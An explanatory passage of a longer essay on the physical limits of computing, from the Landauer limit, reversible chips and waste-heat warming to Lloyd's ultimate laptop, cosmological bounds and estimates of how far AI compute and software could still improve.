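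The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 costs $30,000 to buy but uses only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips became free and 207 times as efficient, the electricity for the same work would still cost about $15. The total cost of a calculation could therefore fall at most about 2,200-fold while electricity prices stayed the same. That equals 11 doublings of price-performance, which would take 15 years at Kurzweil's recent rate of one every 16 months. His 2001 formula requires price-performance to rise more than a hundred-million-fold between 2023 and 2045. Conventional chips can't deliver that if buyers have to pay for electricity.

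The estimate assumes chips that use electric charge, keep memory separate from processing, and lose the energy stored in their wires. Kurzweil would expect a new paradigm to remove one of these restrictions, and the last affects energy use the most.

### Reversible computing

A computer that never erases information doesn't have to release a minimum amount of heat. Suppose a circuit has to compute a AND b AND c. A conventional circuit computes a AND b, combines the result with c, and later overwrites the intermediate result. A reversible circuit writes a AND b onto a blank scratch bit, then combines that bit with c and writes the answer onto another blank bit. It then runs the first step backwards, which makes the scratch bit blank again. This takes three steps instead of two, and the circuit has to keep its inputs.

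Bennett explains that any deterministic computation can run as a series of reversible steps if the computer saves a copy of the input. The computer can copy the answer and then run the calculation backwards to clear its working memory. In principle, this doesn't have to take much more time or memory than the original program.

Reversible logic saves energy only if the hardware recovers its charge. When a conventional chip connects a wire to a fixed voltage, half of the energy CV² becomes heat immediately and the other half does so when the wire discharges. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the loss during charging is only about

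CV²·(RC/t)

where R is the circuit's resistance and t is much longer than RC. The rest of the stored energy can flow back to the power supply. Engineers call this adiabatic operation. Taking twice as long halves the loss.

*RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing such circuits, explains that the logic and the hardware have to work together because charge can return only along a conducting path, and that path exists only if the circuit undoes its calculation. On a real chip, irreversible logic therefore wastes the whole switching energy, which is thousands of times the Landauer limit. Reversible computing could save a lot of energy even if it never came near that limit.

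Reversible computing needs extra wires and scratch bits, as well as time to undo calculations. *RENESIS* reports that adiabatic circuits trade speed for energy roughly one for one, which makes them best suited to repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy. At the H100's prices, this trade would cost more than it saves. Running chips at a tenth of the speed would cut the electricity bill for a given amount of work from $3,000 to $300, but it would take ten times as many chips, at a cost of $300,000 instead of $30,000. Slowing down saves money only once hardware costs less than the electricity it uses, though it could still make sense for a company with plenty of money and too little power.

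The London company Vaire Computing tested a chip called Ice River in 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the power supply that recycles energy is on the chip. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company had concentrated on this power supply and kept the logic simple, with adders and circuits that shift bits along a line. Vaire claimed that the technology could halve the energy used by many computations, Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune, but nobody had independently verified the claim.

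The measured savings were smaller. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that Vaire achieved energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 million cycles per second. If these factors are the energy used without recovery divided by the energy used with it, the savings are 44% and 29%. The second figure is close to the 30% in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. A factor of 1.41 is half a doubling, and at their recent pace conventional chips take about 16 months to improve by that much.

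FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire aims to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. It also mentions estimates that reversible chips could eventually be 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones, a theoretical gain of about 12 doublings. Ice River shows that a chip can recover energy at a useful speed, but not that a large processor could do so once the energy used by all the additional circuitry is counted.

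### What colder chips can gain

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a chip at 3 kelvin could erase a bit with a hundredth of the heat it would release at 300. But a refrigerator has to move that heat to the warm surroundings. Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2* gives the thermodynamic limit for refrigerators, from which the least work needed to remove one joule is

(Th − Tc)/Tc joules

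where Tc is the temperature of the chip and Th that of the surroundings. At 3 kelvin, removing each joule takes at least 99 more. Adding the chip's heat to the refrigerator's work gives

kTc ln 2 × (1 + (Th − Tc)/Tc) = kTh ln 2

The chip's temperature cancels out, so refrigeration on Earth can't lower the total energy below the room-temperature limit. A computer would need colder surroundings.

Today's chips are so far above the limit that cooling could still help them. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the voltage needed to change a transistor's current tenfold could fall from 60 to about 15 millivolts. If the supply voltage fell in proportion, CV² would drop to 6.6% of its former value. Including the energy used by a perfect refrigerator, the total would be 26%. With a refrigerator that used three times as much energy, as a good household one does relative to its own minimum,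 it would be 64%. So even under favourable assumptions, cooling would bring at most two doublings of energy efficiency, and probably less than one.

### How growing energy use warms the planet

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whatever its source. A fusion reactor would emit no carbon dioxide, but its electricity would still warm the Earth. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), by the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, puts today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases. If energy use kept growing exponentially, waste heat would eventually become the larger of the two.

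The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), calculates the result by balancing the heat that reaches the Earth against the heat it radiates into space:

T = [(F(1 − α) + p·e^(rt))/(4σ)]^(1/4) + 33

T is the average surface temperature in kelvin. F is the strength of sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, and α is the fraction of it that the Earth reflects, 29%. The term p·e^(rt) is waste heat, which starts at p = 0.1 in 2000 and grows at a rate r. Murphy divides the heat by the area of the Earth's disc as seen from the Sun, which is a quarter of the Earth's surface area. The constant σ, 5.67 × 10^-8, links temperature to radiation, and the 33 degrees allow for the natural greenhouse effect. The table applies this equation to growth of 2% a year.

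| Year | Waste heat per square metre of surface | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 0.18 watts | 0.05 °C |
| 2200 | 1.3 watts | 0.35 °C |
| 2300 | 9.5 watts | 2.5 °C |
| 2400 | 69 watts | 17 °C |
| 2500 | 499 watts | 83 °C |

The average temperature would reach the boiling point of water around 2500. In Murphy's example, this takes just over 400 years because he assumes that energy use grows 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. US energy use had grown even faster since 1650, at 2.9% a year, according to the original version of his argument, Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). At 1% a year, the boiling point is about a thousand years away. Balbi and Lingam likewise find that annual growth of 1% to 3% would make the Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years.

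The true limit would come earlier, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) cites climate models in which a 10% to 21% increase in sunlight starts a runaway greenhouse effect. At 2% growth, waste heat would match that increase between about 2350 and 2385. In Murphy's equation, blocking all sunlight would delay boiling by only about 19 years.

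Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat only if they reflect less light than whatever they cover. But Murphy's 2011 post estimates that panels on all the world's land could provide only 7,000 terawatts. Energy use growing by 2% a year from about 18 terawatts would pass that level in about 300 years. Further growth would then need another source, such as fusion or sunlight collected in space, which would add heat to the Earth.

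Murphy thinks energy use will stop growing long before any of this could happen, and he points out that its growth has already been weakening for 50 years. His calculation shows that energy use on Earth can't keep growing at 2% for another five centuries, which rules out one form of endless exponential growth. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, criticizes Murphy's economic reasoning but accepts the physics.

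### Can output grow without more energy?

Economic output is a sum of money, so it can grow without energy if people produce more value from each joule. Abbot and Malani separate the two with a simple identity:

growth of energy use = population growth + growth of income per person − growth of output per unit of energy

Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year and income per person by 1.73%, while energy use per unit of income fell by 1.20%, so total energy use grew by 2.07% a year. If population stopped growing and the other two rates continued, energy use would grow by 0.53% a year. Abbot and Malani estimate that it would then reach the heat limit in 1,500 to 2,000 years, though their formula for the runaway greenhouse gives about 1,300 to 1,400. If income per person also grew by 1.2% a year instead of 1.73%, energy use would not have to grow.

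Murphy first objects that efficiency also has limits. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical best, so neither can keep improving by 1% a year for centuries.

Murphy's second objection concerns prices. If energy and materials stopped growing when they made up half the economy, while total output kept growing tenfold per century, their share would fall to 5% after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred. Food and energy would become almost free, even though their supply is fixed and nobody can live without them. He thinks their prices would instead settle at some minimum share of income, which would stop the rest of the economy from growing.

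This objection is weaker than the first. Farming has shrunk to about 1% of US output, although people need food as much as ever. A resource in fixed supply could still become expensive if demand kept growing, but that depends on how easily people can replace it with other things. Abbot and Malani tried a range of plausible assumptions about population, innovation and the role of energy in production. In some cases the economy reached the heat limit within a few hundred years, and in others it never did. Physics therefore limits growth in energy use much more firmly than growth in output.

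Computing is unusual because its efficiency can still improve over a hundredfold, but its use is growing much faster than the economy. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes a projection by Nachtrieb and Smith in which AI uses as much electricity by about 2050 as the rest of the world. Once efficiency stops improving, energy use has to grow as fast as the number of operations. If computing used 0.1 terawatts at that point and the number of operations doubled every year, it would pass the world's present energy use of 18 terawatts within eight years. After 17 years, it would produce enough heat to start a runaway greenhouse effect, according to the lower of Abbot and Malani's two estimates. Better software could still get more useful results from each operation, but the number of operations could keep increasing only if it grew more slowly, chips were reversible, or computers released their heat away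 from the Earth.

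## The most computation that matter can perform

A perfectly reversible computer could avoid the Landauer limit, which applies only to erasing information. But quantum mechanics would still restrict how fast a system with a given energy can change, and a region of given size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Neither limit depends on how engineers build the computer, so no new paradigm can remove them.

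### Energy limits speed

A computer takes a step when it moves from one state to another that a measurement can tell apart from the first with certainty. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, treat such a move, like flipping a bit from 0 to 1, as the elementary operation of computing. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved in 1998 that an isolated system with average energy E needs at least a time

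t = h/(4E)

for one of these moves, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. E counts only energy above the lowest level the system can have.

The proof is short. A quantum state combines components of definite energy, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t begins at 1 and has to reach 0 before the two are fully distinguishable. The overlap is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. From the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x from zero upwards, Margolus and Levitin derived

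real part ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) × imaginary part

When the overlap is zero, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1. An equal mixture of energies 0 and 2E reaches the limit exactly.

A computer with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations per second, where h is Planck's constant, or 6 × 10^33 per second for each joule. It can sustain that rate only by switching back and forth between two states, and can go half as fast through a long sequence of different states. The computer must contain this energy but need not use it up. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total rate, because each then runs proportionally slower.

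An older bound, by Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm, replaces E with the spread of the system's energies. By itself, it would allow a system with little energy but a huge spread to change arbitrarily fast, which the newer bound rules out. Few systems reach the newer bound. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), a system with some probability of being in every possible state never reaches it.

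The biophysicist Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. In its usual form, a mass m can process at most

mc²/h bits per second

where c is the speed of light. That is 1.36 × 10^50 for one kilogram, a quarter of what the Margolus-Levitin formula gives. Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with the quantum uncertainty relation between energy and time, and his argument concerned the energy needed to communicate a bit. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, reports that critics found he had misinterpreted that relation and ignored the possibility that several states share one energy. His figure was close, but Margolus and Levitin's result has a sounder derivation.

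### Size and energy limit memory

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on information in 1981, after studying what happens to entropy when matter falls into a black hole. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) gives it as a limit on entropy, and dividing by k ln 2 converts it to bits:

bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, E is its total energy including its mass, and ħ is h/2π. One kilogram in a one-litre sphere could hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits. A black hole holds exactly as much as the formula allows for its size.

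Bekenstein's bound is less secure than the speed limit. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) calls it a conjecture and describes counterexamples to simple versions. For instance, quantum effects between walls can make the energy of the fields inside negative, and the formula would then give a negative limit on information, so a sensible version must also count the energy of the walls. The bound would also fail if nature had an enormous number of different kinds of particle, because a single particle could then store a lot of information through its kind alone.

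*Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) explains that the entropy and energy of a finite region aren't well defined on their own. Comparing the region with the same region of empty space gives a version of the Bekenstein bound that follows from quantum mechanics and special relativity. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) argues that this version still doesn't fully express Bekenstein's idea of a limit set by size and energy. The dispute matters little for computers, because ordinary matter stays far below the bound.

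### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In *Nature* in August 2000, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd applied these ideas to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass took part in computing, its energy would be mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, and 4E/h gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

Lloyd calculated the memory by counting the distinguishable states of a litre of pure radiation with that energy, rather than by using Bekenstein's bound. The radiation would have a temperature T of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin and an entropy of 4E/(3T), which corresponds to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Each bit could flip about 10^19 times a second, or roughly ten billion times while light crosses the machine, so distant parts would have to work almost independently.

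Nobody could build this "ultimate laptop". All its matter would have to become energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion that had to be contained and controlled. Correcting errors would be just as difficult, because even a reversible computer has to erase bits to remove them, which releases heat. Lloyd calculates that the machine would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. At that error rate it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would need the energy of another kilogram of matter in less than a nanosecond.

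Lloyd points out that experimental quantum computers already reach the speed limit on a small scale, flipping bits as fast as the energy of the interaction allows. They are nonetheless slow because almost all their energy remains in the form of mass.

He also considers a less extreme design that uses ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and ordinary electromagnetic forces flipped it 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. This limit is more relevant to engineers, though still remote. Reading out even 10^23 bits one at a time, at a trillion bits a second, would take about 3,000 years.

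### The Sun, the speed of light and the expanding universe

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes inward growth, which makes a fixed amount of matter compute better, from outward growth, which turns more matter into computers. Lloyd's laptop is the limit of inward growth, while outward growth is limited first by energy.

The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, nearly 10,000 times humanity's present energy use. The Sun's total output is 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about two billion times as much. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that one calculation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so the Landauer limit at room temperature allows about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. At that efficiency, all the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 5 × 10^36 calculations per second, and the whole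 Sun about 10^46, though reversible computers could do more.

Expansion beyond the Solar System can continue for a very long time, but the speed of light prevents it from staying exponential. If a civilization expands in all directions at that speed, the volume it has reached after t years is proportional to t³, so its growth rate is 3/t. That is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise describes growth beyond the Solar System as slow and cubic, although the galaxy has some 200 billion stars.

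*Universal Limits on Computation*, by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, derives a limit on all future computation from the energy that could ever be collected. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so anything beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, recedes faster than light and can never be reached. Krauss and Starkman imagine machines that spread at nearly the speed of light, convert matter into radiation and beam it home. The machines can send energy back only from within half the distance to the horizon, which is an eighth of the volume within the horizon. Expansion also stretches the radiation on its way, leaving an eighth of its energy on average. A sixty-fourth of the energy within the horizon, about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, could therefore be collected. This calculation treats the expansion as purely exponential, and correcting for the matter in today's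 universe would roughly double the figure.

In such a universe, even empty space has a temperature, about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, and a computer can't cool below it without using energy. At that temperature, handling a bit takes at least 2.6 × 10^-53 joules. Dividing the available energy by this amount gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. Krauss and Starkman note that this is comparable to the total that Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives for everything the universe could have computed so far.

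Their result assumes that the energy driving the acceleration stays constant. If it grew over time, the limit would be much stricter. Reversible computing could in principle get more computation from the same energy. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) presents it as a promising way for a civilization to survive indefinitely, but also gives the main objection, that erasing information can't be reversible. A computer with finite memory must eventually either erase something or repeat itself.

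### How the shape of growth decides when a ceiling matters

An Nvidia H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and cards of this class weigh one or two kilograms, so today's best hardware performs roughly 10^15 operations per second per kilogram. Lloyd's limit is 5 × 10^35 times higher, or 119 doublings. At 1.5 years per doubling, reaching it would take about 180 years.

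The table gives the year in which growth from 2026 would reach each limit. The first row starts from Forethought's figure of 10^13 operations per joule for current chips. The rows for sunlight, the Sun and the universe start from about 10^23 operations per second, the total for the world's AI chips if they use 0.2% of the world's electricity. The column for Kurzweil's formula uses only its rising growth rate, because the formula itself describes computing per $1,000. In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes 1.5 years.

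| Limit | Gain needed | Doubling every 1.5 years | Rate of Kurzweil's formula | Hyperbolic, a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, per joule | 3 × 10^6 | 2058 | 2043 | 2043 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 5 × 10^13 | 2094 | 2059 | 2047 |
| The Sun's whole output | 10^23 | 2141 | 2075 | 2048 |
| Ordinary matter, per kilogram | 10^25 | 2151 | 2078 | 2048 |
| Lloyd's limit, per kilogram | 5 × 10^35 | 2204 | 2093 | 2048 |
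| Krauss and Starkman's total | about 10^90 | 2471 | 2144 | 2048 |

These dates come from arithmetic and aren't forecasts. The date in the last row is impossible, because nobody could gather matter from billions of light years away within a few centuries. Krauss and Starkman say only that Moore's law can't last more than 600 years. Lloyd estimated that computers would take 250 years to get from a laptop of the year 2000 to his limit, but he thought the trend was highly unlikely to last that long.

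The starting figures are rough too. A complete server weighs perhaps ten times as much per chip as a bare card, and using that weight would delay reaching Lloyd's limit by five years at a constant rate of growth. The operations also differ, since a chip's operation is a whole multiplication or addition, whereas Lloyd counts single bit flips. If each calculation takes between 100 and 1,000 flips, chips would reach the limit 10 to 15 years earlier.

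Such errors matter less when growth accelerates faster. A thousandfold error in Lloyd's limit shifts the date of reaching it by 15 years if growth continues at a constant rate, but by only about four years under Kurzweil's formula. On the hyperbolic curve, the gains needed for the Sun's output and for Lloyd's limit come less than six weeks apart. If growth follows an S-curve, it may end long before reaching any of these limits.

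Kurzweil expected the limits of matter and energy to become an issue "within a couple of centuries", but not in this century. That is right for Lloyd's limit if computing keeps doubling every 1.5 years, but not if it follows Kurzweil's own formula, which gives 3 × 10^57 calculations per second for $1,000 by 2099. At Lloyd's limit, that would take 6,000 tonnes of matter converted entirely to energy. So the formula can't hold to the end of the century, even if it had been perfectly accurate since 2000.

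### Is a ceiling on computing a ceiling on intelligence?

A computer that has reached its maximum speed can still keep learning. In Kurzweil's first model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so it grows linearly when computing power is constant. Memory sets a firmer limit, because a finite machine can store only a finite amount of knowledge. It can also run only a finite number of different programs, so better software can't improve its abilities forever.

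Intelligence is different from speed. Hutter imagines a simulated world in which everything, including the inhabitants' thoughts, runs faster and faster. The inhabitants would notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down. People outside would see a speed explosion that soon became incomprehensible, but nobody would have become more intelligent.

He also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. In tic-tac-toe it does, since no player can improve on perfect play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play would take an astronomical amount of computing. Hutter measures general intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals across all possible environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run, has the highest. Machines could come ever closer to its score without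 reaching it.

A bounded score can still look like an explosion on another scale. If a chess program's score I rises steadily towards 1, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity as play becomes perfect. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural for chess, because the last small step adds little, but he allows that a tiny advantage might decide everything among nearly perfect competitors. He doubts that people are already close to the maximum, though he can't rule it out. His argument shows that intelligence has a ceiling on at least one reasonable definition, but not how far above people that ceiling is.

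### How far AI could improve

Forethought tries to estimate how far computing is from its physical limits in what it calls a rough research note. It measures effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently software uses it, and considers three sources of improvement.

| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 |
| Chip technology | about 2 with current designs, 6 near the Landauer limit |
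| Number of chips | about 5 with energy captured on Earth, 14 with the whole Sun |

Forethought bases its software estimate on a comparison with people. It puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations, and assumed, before GPT-6 existed, that training it would take 10^29. If an operation is equally useful in both, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Software could also learn more efficiently than people, who spend little of their lives studying, have to communicate through language, and are products of blind evolution. Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for this, which gives a range of nine to 15, and takes the middle, 12. This is the least certain of the figures because nobody knows how to compare brains and software precisely.

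The figure for energy on Earth is also generous. It depends on AI's share of electricity rising a hundredfold and on solar power multiplying the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Multiplying today's electricity supply alone by 3,000 gives around 10,000 terawatts, more than Murphy's estimate for solar panels on all the world's land.

Software alone could then raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude, software and chip technology together by 18, and all three by 23 on Earth or 32 with the whole Sun. Gaining 12 orders of magnitude from software would take 25 years if efficiency kept tripling every year, or 12 years if it grew tenfold a year. Even if the true figure for software is only half as large, physical limits would still allow a long period of rapid growth.

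Other limits could stop growth much sooner. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several, including the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do and the lack of training data in many fields. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Toby Ord, who wrote the paper, thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI took over research, become exponential once each round of improvement could get no shorter, and then flatten as the remaining improvements ran out, completing an S-curve.
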